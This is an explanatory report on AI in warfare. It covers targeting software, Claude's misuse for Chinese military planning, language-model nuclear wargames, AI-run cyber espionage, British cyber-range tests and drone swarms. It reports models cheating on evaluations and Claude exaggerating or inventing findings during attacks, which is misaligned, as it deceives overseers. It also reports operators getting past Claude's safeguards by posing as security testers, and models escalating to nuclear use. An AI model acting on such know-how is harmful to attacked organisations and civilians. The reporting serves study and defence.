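A decision-support system is software that sorts information and proposes options to a commander. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes six functions that define such a system. The best-known American example, the Maven Smart System, shows how these functions work together when an army corps directs its artillery.

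Maven combines sensor reports, imagery, intelligence, weather and the positions of friendly units into a single picture that it keeps up to date. It can show an artillery officer which threats are most pressing and which guns are best placed to hit them. Each user can arrange the display to suit the job, and other headquarters can share the picture. Once a person approves a strike, the system sends the target and the firing order directly to the artillery's computers, so nobody has to retype the coordinates.

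A China-based researcher used Claude to build an electronic warfare planning suite with much the same logic. Electronic warfare means using radio and radar waves to detect, jam or deceive an enemy's equipment. The suite had about 16 modules and went through 12 versions. Its input was a list of an opponent's radars, anti-aircraft missile sites, command posts and communications centres. It calculated each radar's range and how well jamming would work against it, and ranked the sites by value and vulnerability. It then proposed which sites to suppress first and how to assign jamming flights to them over a campaign of several days. It also modelled the area that American-made Patriot and THAAD-class missile defences can cover.

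Partway through the project, the researcher replaced the default scenario with 12 targets in Taiwan, including a command bunker, an early-warning radar, Patriot and Taiwanese Tien Kung missile batteries, major air bases and a regional command headquarters. Anthropic found links to Chinese research institutions, including the Academy of Military Sciences of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

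The change of scenario shows what the researcher thought the software was for, but not whether any PLA unit has the suite or would trust it. The proposals can also be no better than the data on Taiwan's radars, whose operators can move them, switch them off or change how they transmit. But the researcher had connected the suite to a second model on an internal network, so work could presumably continue after the ban.

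### What Maven has changed, and what slows others down

The US military has publicly gone furthest with this kind of software, and its experience is the best guide to what a rival might gain. The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, with rather poor results. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that by 2022, a team of 20 using Maven was doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Maven had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every US combatant command had licences by early 2026.

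The ratio of 20 to 2,000 is hard to interpret because the two figures are nearly two decades apart, and sensors, networks and ordinary software all improved in that time. An invasion also strains a headquarters in ways that other work does not. AI accounts for some of the difference, but nobody has published a comparison that would show how much.

The US military relied on AI tools in Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US forces in the Middle East, said in March that AI tools could turn work that had taken "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", and that people would always decide what to shoot. Press reports credit Maven with helping to sustain the fast pace of targeting. This evidence comes from journalists and a commander describing his own campaign, and it doesn't establish how many more targets the military hit because of the tools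 or how often it chose the wrong ones.

Software could also shorten the planning of air strikes. US doctrine allows 72 hours to plan a day's air missions, because planners have to match every target with a weapon, an aircraft, a qualified crew and refueling tankers. In 2003 General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq, was repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit targets that had suddenly become urgent. Delivery companies already solve a similar scheduling problem every day, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to cut the scheduling step from between 12 and 18 hours to a few hours, including human review.

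The same two analysts think that getting hold of the military's own data is harder than writing the software. Much of that data sits in spreadsheets and slides that belong to individual units. A scheduling system may find two suitable aircraft and two available pilots but have no data on whether the pilots are qualified to fire the missile in question, so someone has to ring the squadron. Data owners are often reluctant to share, partly because they fear that others will misread their records.

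Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list China, Israel and Ukraine among the countries that have experimented with these systems for both strategic and tactical decisions. The 2025 Annual Threat Assessment's judgement about language models in Chinese attack networks supports this. There is no obvious reason why Chinese units should keep tidier records than American ones, and China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its engineers have had fewer chances to see their systems fail in combat. But exercises can partly substitute for combat experience, and Maven went from a poor first trial to routine use in about two years. If the PLA made similar progress, an American ship or air base in the western Pacific would have less time to move or defend itself after a Chinese sensor spotted it.

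Equipment may be the tighter constraint for Russia. A procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to look for intermediaries in mainland China and Hong Kong who could supply European-made goods, including German magnetic sensors. The manager's briefings openly described the scheme as a way around European trade controls. AI sped up the search and the paperwork, but the bureau still depended on foreign suppliers and middlemen willing to take the risk. This is only one firm, so its difficulties don't show that Russia as a whole faces the same ones.

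### How faster command could cause escalation

Faster decisions help a commander who is right, but in a crisis between nuclear powers they can also remove the hours in which somebody might have noticed an error. For example, an AI system might report that enemy missile launchers are leaving their base, rate this as preparation for an attack, and propose a strike before they disperse. The launchers may be on an exercise. The commander's staff could look for other signs of war or telephone the other side if they had a day to think. If they have only ten minutes, they have to choose between trusting the system and possibly losing their own forces, and they may assume that the enemy's staff faces the same choice.

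People tend to rely too much on computer-generated answers, which researchers call automation bias. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a form of it specific to systems like Maven, which combine hundreds of sources. Officers learn to check any report against a second source, but they may stop because the system appears to have done this already. Yet two entries on the screen can come from the same faulty sensor, and an officer who sees only the combined picture cannot easily tell.

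The software can make mistakes without warning its users. A program trained to recognise tanks from pictures of European winters may fail in a desert, or in combat when only blurred images are available. It may also report a wrong identification with high confidence, and armed forces generally lack tools that detect such failures automatically. An enemy can cause these failures deliberately by feeding false signals to sensors or corrupting the data the system relies on. Armies have long used decoys, but if every headquarters relies on the same shared picture, one successful deception would mislead them all at once.

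Once AI lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, a defence ministry will be tempted to keep only those 20. But some steps still take as long as they did before, particularly judging whether a strike is wise, and a smaller staff has fewer people to do that. The smaller staff would also struggle to do the work by hand if the AI system failed.

But people without AI make terrible mistakes too. NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in 1999, and an American aircraft struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015. Planners who copy target lists between spreadsheets and slides can work from different versions, which risks killing civilians or friendly troops. Shared software would reduce that risk, and the time saved could go into checking. Whether AI makes escalation more likely therefore depends a good deal on how commanders use that time. Admiral Cooper and the press reports both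 stressed speed in the Iran campaign, which suggests that at least some of the time saved went into striking faster.

AI could also influence decisions to use nuclear weapons, even though seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that people will keep control of those decisions. A president or general can make the final decision and still base it on a summary, a threat assessment and a list of options that a model helped to write.

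### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have studied what such advice might look like by having language models play wargames. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues put several models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and some fell into arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their choices shifted with details of the scenario. The study is one of the few with a human comparison, but it gave participants no nuclear options, and the models it tested are now several generations old.

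Later experiments gave the models more time to reason and an opponent to consider. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model led a fictional nuclear power loosely based on the early Cold War United States or Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The available actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

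At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games, and at least one threatened a strategic nuclear attack in 76%. No model ever made a concession, though the game offered eight ways to do so. The most conciliatory move any model chose was to return to the starting position. The other side backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

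All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately in one case. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a very high level of escalation, and a rule raised it to all-out nuclear war. The rule occasionally replaced a player's action with a more extreme one to imitate accidents and unauthorised acts.

GPT-5.2 also behaved very differently when time was short. Without a deadline, it was restrained, rarely used nuclear weapons, and lost all four of its games against the other models. With a deadline, it used nuclear weapons in every game and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that a model that looks safe in one test may become dangerous under time pressure, which faster command would create. Since the deadlines came with particular scenarios, the experiment cannot completely separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

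The press took up the 95% figure, but sources differ slightly on what it measures. King's College London applies it to nuclear threats in its announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), whereas the paper also gives it for the actual use of tactical nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, note the alarming headlines that followed this and similar experiments.

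There are good reasons not to read the games as forecasts of what states would do. *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, objects that they offer "limited insights into real-world escalation dynamics" and favours detailed scenarios, such as a crisis over Taiwan in 2030, that draw on exercises with human players. Real leaders have allies, advisers and voters, and they are afraid of dying. They also don't play by Payne's scoring rules, under which the side that escalated further on a given turn gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. The rules also wore down both sides' forces, but a player that wanted to win had a strong incentive to escalate. The games also described one of the two leaders as an unpredictable risk-taker. Payne acknowledges that the scenarios are artificial and that 21 games are too few for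 firm statistics.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different design and found models much less inclined to escalate. It gave eight models 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked them to recommend one of a fixed set of actions. It varied which country was asking for advice and put every question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, while threats made up 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

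Part of the gap between 2% and 95% comes from the number of decisions in each game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so the two players together made roughly 31 decisions per game. If every decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47%. The scoring rules and each side's habit of answering escalation with escalation are likely sources of the rest. The comparison is rough because the models and scenarios differed, but it suggests that a low rate of dangerous advice on single questions would offer little reassurance in a long crisis.

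The models' recommendations depended more on which country they were advising than on added sentences about threats to its survival and possible nuclear strikes. Models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and in 10% when advising the United States. This gap may partly reflect real doctrine, since models often reasoned from a country's stated policies, such as China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. GLM and DeepSeek made nuclear recommendations most readily and ERNIE least readily, though all three are Chinese. A foreign military's choice of model could therefore affect the advice its commanders receive, even if it chose only among models from one country.

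The answers were also unstable. Across all eight models, the five runs of an identical escalation question produced the same answer only 43% of the time. For about a quarter of these questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Jensen and colleagues did not put the questions to human experts, who might disagree among themselves nearly as much. The fixed options also left out negotiation, consulting allies and asking for more information, all of which a real adviser could suggest. But a staff officer in a hurry would probably ask the question only once, and could not tell that another run might have recommended something else.

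## AI-run cyberattacks and cyberweapons

In a growing number of cyberattacks, AI agents carry out most of the operation, while people choose the target and approve the most sensitive steps. Spies have already used such agents against governments and companies. In British government tests, the strongest models took over a well-secured simulated network without human help. It is less clear whether AI helps attackers more than defenders, because defenders use the same models to find flaws that need fixing.

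### The stages of an intrusion

In most intrusions, the attackers study the target (reconnaissance), get into one account or computer (entry), use it to reach others (spread), and then steal data or do damage. "Cyberweapon" usually means code that can disable or destroy something at that last stage, though some writers also use the word for the exploits that get an attacker in.

Reconnaissance used to take skilled people a long time, because they had to list a target's internet-facing systems and check each one for weak points. AI agents can now do this for many targets at once, though people still decide whom to attack.

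Attackers can break into a system by exploiting a software flaw, using a stolen password or tricking an employee. AI helps with all three by finding flaws and writing exploits, testing stolen passwords in bulk, and setting up phishing campaigns. But phishing still depends on an employee being fooled, and some operators still want a person to approve the break-in.

Once inside a network, attackers look for more passwords and keys, then try them on other systems. This repetitive work suits AI agents, which can test each password or key on every system and record what it opens. Agents can also copy stolen data and pick out the valuable parts, leaving people to decide what to keep. Causing damage may require more specialised knowledge than stealing data. Someone who wants to wreck a power station has to know how its equipment will respond, and the best-documented AI-run campaigns by states provide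 little evidence of whether agents can work this out, because those states were seeking information.

### A Chinese campaign and a Russian one

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to try to break into roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the attempts succeeded.

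The operators entered a target, and their software divided the attack into small tasks for a group of Claude agents. Each task looked legitimate on its own. The operators also claimed to work for cybersecurity firms and convinced Claude that it was testing clients' defences. This deception worked for a while, but Anthropic's systems eventually detected the sustained activity.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, the use of stolen credentials to get deeper into networks, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, writing an exploit and breaking in, while a person spent 2 to 10 minutes on review and approval. Claude then spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, which needed 5 to 20 minutes of a person's time. If each intrusion needs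 10 minutes of review for every four hours of Claude's work, one person could in principle supervise about two dozen at once.

In practice, the operators had to do more checking because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Newer models complete far longer attacks in tests, so the models of 2025 are a poor guide to how large that obstacle is now.

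The group mostly used freely available security tools, and the main thing it built itself was the software that connected those tools to Claude. Other attackers could therefore copy the approach without writing advanced malware. By September 2026, Anthropic had found that every class of attacker it investigated, including criminals who steal data for extortion, was working in much the same way.

The Russian espionage operator in that September report used more elaborate tools. Anthropic's attribution is consistent with public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, Microsoft's name for a group the US government ties to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operator targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In one part of the campaign, it took email from at least eight, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education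 institute.

The operator's agents rebuilt detected malware so that security products no longer recognised it, then put the new version on a temporary server, ready for use. Some of the malware also blocked security updates on victims' computers, so the computers would not get new signatures, the patterns security software uses to recognise known threats.

Anthropic argues that AI has, "at least in theory", "inverted the cost back onto defenders". A rebuilt program can evade software that looks for familiar code, but it still has to do something on the victim's network, such as copying whole mailboxes. Defenders who watch for unusual behaviour would have a better chance of catching it than those who look only for familiar code.

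It is unclear how much either group would have achieved without AI. AI may make a larger difference to people with less experience. Anthropic also investigated Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in the city of Changsha, who targeted about 50 organisations. At least two were undergraduates. The operators' AI agents searched around the clock for zero-days, which are flaws the software maker does not know about or has not fixed. One automated process found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network equipment in a single month. Another effort found several in a major security product, and the operators confirmed these in their own laboratory.

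Anthropic says a shortage of working exploits, and of people skilled enough to use them, has historically limited cyber operations. The students' results suggest that AI is easing the shortage of exploits. However, the students already had some experience. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking.

### What the British tests measured

Developers restrict the use of their strongest models, so observed campaigns cannot show what those models could do. AISI tests this directly on its cyber ranges. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the institute's 32-step attack on a small corporate network. It completed the full attack in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

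Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reported results for a newer version of Mythos Preview in May. That version also completed "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system, the kind that runs machinery in a factory or power plant. No model had done so before. Of the tests described here, this one comes closest to physical sabotage, although the plant was simulated.

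The Last Ones was weakly defended, and its designers had planted a route through it. AISI then built harder ranges in consultation with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the hardest range so far, a corporate network with stronger security controls. It had no planted route, so the models had to find weaknesses the designers had left by accident.

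| Month in 2026 | Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| May | The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| May | Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
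| December | Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6 Astra has 11 attempts in the table because an infrastructure fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, though it might still fail in others. If its true success rate were below about 78%, the chance of 12 straight successes would be less than one in 20.

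Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fastest run as 5 hours 18 minutes, with an estimated computing cost of $50. It also notes that the task was easier because AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model extra access. A real security team might have noticed the intruder and shut it out. The results show that the model can find and exploit a route through a hardened network, but they do not measure how often it would succeed against a company actively defending itself.

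Safeguards considerably limit what users can do with the public version. When OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's refusals, it refused 91.5% of the cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can try again, and if each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. But OpenAI applies stricter refusals to accounts it considers risky and monitors them more closely, so repeated attempts would not be independent.

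Open-weight models have no such account controls. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, since renamed), jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 and found that it trailed the leading closed US models on cyber ability. Developers can try to make an open model safer by removing dangerous material from its training data. AISI tested this on protein models and found that it worked, but that the effect might not last if someone trained the model further. That would be a serious problem for hacking skills, because attackers could retrain a model on the plentiful public material about hacking.

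Price is unlikely to stop attackers. The Decoder reported AISI's costs for using 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, in one attempt on a range. An attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 roughly matched Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. At $85 an attempt, a model that succeeded three times in ten would cost less than $300 per success on average.

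Other measurements point to rapid progress. AISI estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured in the hours a human expert would need. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capility is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 the institute estimated this length was doubling every 4.7 months, compared with every 8 months in its November 2025 estimate. The earlier rate implies almost threefold growth in a year, and the later one nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

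Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GPT-6 Astra problems on real software and hardware. Its paper *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each of these levels. Neither model solved any of the "Elite" challenges, so some kinds of expert work were still beyond Astra, even though it broke through Zero Energy in every completed run. OpenAI said before Astra's release that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the level in its safety framework at which it expects a model to be able to attack hardened targets without human help.

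Test scores can overstate or understate what models can do. AISI found that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which may make some scores too high. It also found that models solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power, so tests that set a low limit can understate what a patient attacker could do. Models have also broken into real systems during tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

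### The warnings from governments

On June 22, 2026, the heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing partnership (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. Their central judgement appears in the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift*: "The timeline is not years, it is months." The agencies expected frontier models to exceed industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence. They advised organisations to assume that intruders will get in, prepare to contain them quickly, and use AI in their own defences.

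The agencies had more information than outsiders, but their public statement is a forecast, and later evidence only partly supports it. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported in September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since the warning, but attacks had not risen comparably. In early November, the head of the NCSC warned of a possible "unprecedented rise" in incidents, although experts had still not seen exploitation increase in line with the number of known flaws.

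Three weeks later, the NCSC reported that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that many involved software designed for authorised security tests, which attackers combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The agency said these attackers exploited no new weaknesses. Its two November statements can both be true, since existing attackers may have switched to AI without much increasing the total number of attacks.

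At a hearing on June 11, Senator Mark Warner said Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours". Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command, so the public account is second-hand. The NSA declined to comment.

An unnamed US official gave a more cautious account to the Associated Press. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*, the official confirmed that Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested Mythos on highly sensitive government systems. Mythos identified some vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean it had exploited them in that time.

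Shashank Joshi, who quoted Warner in *The Economist*, later said it would be a mistake to take the quotation literally. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Joshi thought the result surely depended on using Mythos with other tools "under very particular conditions". In a letter to the government, more than 100 cybersecurity experts and company leaders called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", since the signatories used other models for similar work.

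The public therefore has good evidence that Mythos found weaknesses in classified systems, but no way to check how far it got. Classified networks are usually separate from the internet, so a foreign hacker would first have to gain the access that an authorised tester may start with. But the experts' letter gives a reason for more concern, because if other models are about as good, restricting Mythos would not keep the ability from adversaries for long.

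### How to test the claim that AI favours attackers

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argues that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. He quotes a security researcher's maxim that begins "All offensive problems are technical problems". Defenders also have to persuade people. An attacker can let an agent try many attacks and lose little if most fail, but a hospital cannot let a defensive agent shut down its patient records because of a false alarm. Someone has to approve the defensive agent's actions and take responsibility for them, which takes time.

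One way to measure the effect of delay is the exposure window, the period in which attackers can exploit a published flaw that an organisation has not yet fixed:

exposure window = patching time − time to a working exploit

Both times start on the day the flaw becomes public. If the result is zero or negative, the organisation has installed the fix before anyone can use the flaw. The numbers in this example are invented:

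| Situation | Patching time | Time to a working exploit | Exposure window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody uses AI | 30 days | 10 days | 20 days |
| Only attackers use AI | 30 days | 1 day | 29 days |
| Both sides use AI | 5 days | 1 day | 4 days |
| Defenders patch within hours | 0.5 days | 1 day | None |

Attackers in the example become ten times faster, but the window grows by less than half. Even an instant exploit would add only 10 days, because the original exploit took 10 days. The NCSC said in May 2025 that the time between disclosure and exploitation had already shrunk to days, so attackers have little left to gain from getting faster. Defenders who still take weeks to install fixes have more room to improve. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice after the Zero Energy result as putting fewer systems on the internet and patching in hours,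 which fits this reasoning.

An organisation's exposure depends on the number of flaws as well as the length of the window for each one. Suppose it learns of 5 flaws a month when nobody uses AI, and each leaves it exposed for 20 days, for a total of 100 flaw-days. If AI finds 40 flaws a month and both sides use it, the window falls to 4 days but the total rises to 160 flaw-days, so the organisation is more exposed even though it patches much faster. Cheap AI agents also let attackers target far more organisations during each window.

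With a zero-day, attackers have an exploit before the flaw becomes public, so the time to an exploit is negative. If they have had the exploit for 60 days when the flaw is disclosed, that time is −60 days, and an organisation that patches 5 days after disclosure has been exposed for 65 days. Faster patching could remove at most 5 of those days, so defenders have to find the flaw before attackers do.

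### The defenders' case

Defenders have gained the most from finding flaws before attackers do. The Next Web (2026) reports that Mythos found thousands of zero-days in major operating systems and browsers, including a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD. Anthropic initially gave only vetted organisations access to the model, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software.

Software makers have used the opportunity to fix flaws. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that large providers were fixing hundreds in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. A single fix can protect every user who installs it, whereas an attacker has to break into each victim separately. Software makers can also examine their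 own source code and test a product before selling it. If AI removes old flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones, attackers will eventually have fewer to use.

The British intelligence agency GCHQ said in an interview with BCS, Britain's computing society, that defenders had quickly stopped some recent attacks on software suppliers. It believed the attackers had written these attacks largely with AI. The attackers lacked the expertise to carry them out successfully. This supports the view that AI increases the number of inexperienced attackers before it makes them skilled, though stronger models will probably narrow that gap.

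The weakness in the defenders' case is the time between finding a flaw and removing it from every machine. Anthropic said that Mythos had detected 23,000 potential vulnerabilities in 1,000 open-source projects. Someone has to check each one and, if it is real, write a fix that does not break anything and get users to install it. Volunteers maintain many of these projects. Attackers can also use a published fix to locate the flaw, which puts anyone who is slow to update at greater risk. Factories and power plants are often slow because installing an update can mean stopping the machinery.

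For now, AI probably favours attackers against organisations that patch slowly, but it may favour defenders where a software maker can find flaws early and update its users automatically. The United States has many organisations of both kinds. Large cloud companies can change their own systems in hours, while a small water utility may have old equipment and no security staff.

Government policy can also affect whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all customers in response. Security experts wrote to the government to object that the order took away some of the best defensive tools while America's adversaries were advancing rapidly. According to Straight Arrow, the order also cut off access for AISI, one of the main institutions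 that test what these models can do.

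## Autonomous weapons and drone swarms

AI models that can write software to break into networks can also write software to steer weapons. Some drones in Ukraine already fly the last part of an attack by themselves, and engineers in several countries are working on drones that choose their own targets and coordinate in groups. An enemy could attack American bases and ships with more of these drones than the defences can stop. The drones could also hit the wrong people before anyone has time to intervene.

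### From remote control to autonomous targeting

Many attack drones are still remote-controlled. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches video from its camera and steers it into the target. These attacks often fail in the last few hundred metres, where the enemy may jam the video link or the target may move too fast for the pilot to follow.

Automated final guidance makes drones less vulnerable to jamming. On current Ukrainian FPV drones, according to Anthropic, the operator locks on to a target and onboard machine vision flies the drone the rest of the way. A person still chooses what to attack, but jamming the link after lock-on no longer protects the target.

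With autonomous target selection, software chooses the target. Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012, sets the US military's policy on such weapons. The Federation of American Scientists reported at the time that the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets" without further human involvement. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current edition, keeps this definition and applies it even if an operator is watching and could override the weapon. A drone that patrols an area and attacks any tank it finds is therefore autonomous, while one that flies itself into a tank its operator picked is semi-autonomous.

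Swarming concerns how drones work together, not who picks the targets. A person could approve every target for a swarm of 50 drones, while a single drone could find and attack targets without approval.

Other governments do not have to use the American definition, and international forums have not agreed on one (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Just Security, a law and policy journal, says people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons. A government can say it opposes autonomous weapons while defining them so narrowly that none of its own qualify. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for a wider definition that would treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system. Under that definition, the command software that finds and ranks targets would matter as much as the drone.

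### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not clearly define what is appropriate. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each strike. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for reviewing new weapons and a working group to oversee the process. Breaking Defense found that it imposed no major new limits on development. Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

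The directive is now under revision again. On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The deadline was September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. According to the office of Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, the memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego objected that a rushed revision could shorten testing and weaken commanders' ability to exercise judgment.

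The Senate Armed Services Committee tried to make the rules firmer and clearer in the draft defence bill it finished on June 10 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The bill would write the review process into law and require that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The military would have to record how each system selected its targets, and log failures and near misses. In the same bill, the committee urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and assigns realistic testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

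### How a swarm works

The drones in a swarm adjust to one another. If each drone has its own pilot or follows a fixed route, the attack is only a large salvo, even if a hundred take off together.

Each drone in a swarm sees only part of the area. One may spot a vehicle that trees hide from the rest, and another may detect a radar. The drones share these findings, so each can act on all of them. They usually send short summaries, such as an object's type and position, because sending video from every drone would overload the radio links.

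The drones then have to divide the work. A central computer can assign the jobs, but the swarm fails if the enemy destroys that computer or cuts it off. The drones can instead divide the jobs among themselves by following common rules, much as taxi drivers might agree that the nearest free car takes each fare.

Coordination lets a swarm hit more targets with the same number of drones. If 20 drones each pick one of 20 targets at random, the chance that none of them picks a given target is (19/20)²⁰, or about 36%. On average, about seven targets would escape, while several others would be hit more than once. If the drones coordinate, they can assign one drone to each target.

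Losses matter less to a swarm than to a formation with a leader. When a drone stops responding, another takes over its job. The swarm keeps working until it has too few drones for the task or the remaining drones are too far apart to communicate.

Swarms are vulnerable to jamming, which can break the links between drones and leave them acting separately on different information about the battle. Sharing information can also spread errors. If one drone misidentifies a school bus as a troop carrier, the rest may do the same. And if all the drones run the same software, a deception that works on one will probably work on the others.

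### Why numbers matter

Suppose 100 drones attack a base that has 40 interceptor missiles, each with an 80% chance of destroying its target. If each interceptor is fired at a different drone, the defenders stop 40 × 0.8 = 32 on average, and 68 get through. More than 95% of the time, between 63 and 73 would get through.

| Drones | Interceptors | Success rate | Stopped on average | Get through on average |
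|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 80% | Nearly all | Fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 40 | 80% | 32 | 68 |
| 100 | 40 | 100% | 40 | 60 |
| 100 | 80 | 80% | 64 | 36 |
| 200 | 40 | 80% | 32 | 168 |

The 30-drone case assumes that the defenders can see whether each shot worked before firing again. The base looks almost invulnerable to that attack, but once the interceptors run out, every extra drone gets through. Perfect interceptors would stop only eight more drones. This effect, called saturation, explains why a defence that performs well against small raids can fail suddenly against a large one.

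This arithmetic predates AI, but AI increases the number of drones an attacker can use at once. Without it, flying 100 FPV drones together would require 100 trained pilots and 100 working video links. AI also makes jamming less effective, and jamming is one of the few cheap defences that can stop many drones at the same time. High-powered microwave weapons, like the American one that a Chinese team studied with Claude's help, could give defenders back some of the advantage because they do not use a missile for each drone.

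Defenders can also run out of money. The cost-exchange ratio compares what a defender pays to stop one drone with what the attacker paid for it:

cost-exchange ratio = (interceptor price ÷ success rate) ÷ drone price

Using invented prices, if an interceptor costs $200,000 and works 80% of the time, each drone it stops costs the defender $250,000 on average. That is 12.5 times the price of a $20,000 drone. The attacker in the example above spends $2 million on 100 drones, while the defender spends $8 million on interceptors and still lets 68 through. If the defender instead used $5,000 interceptor drones that worked half the time, each drone stopped would cost $10,000 on average, half the price of the attacker's drone.

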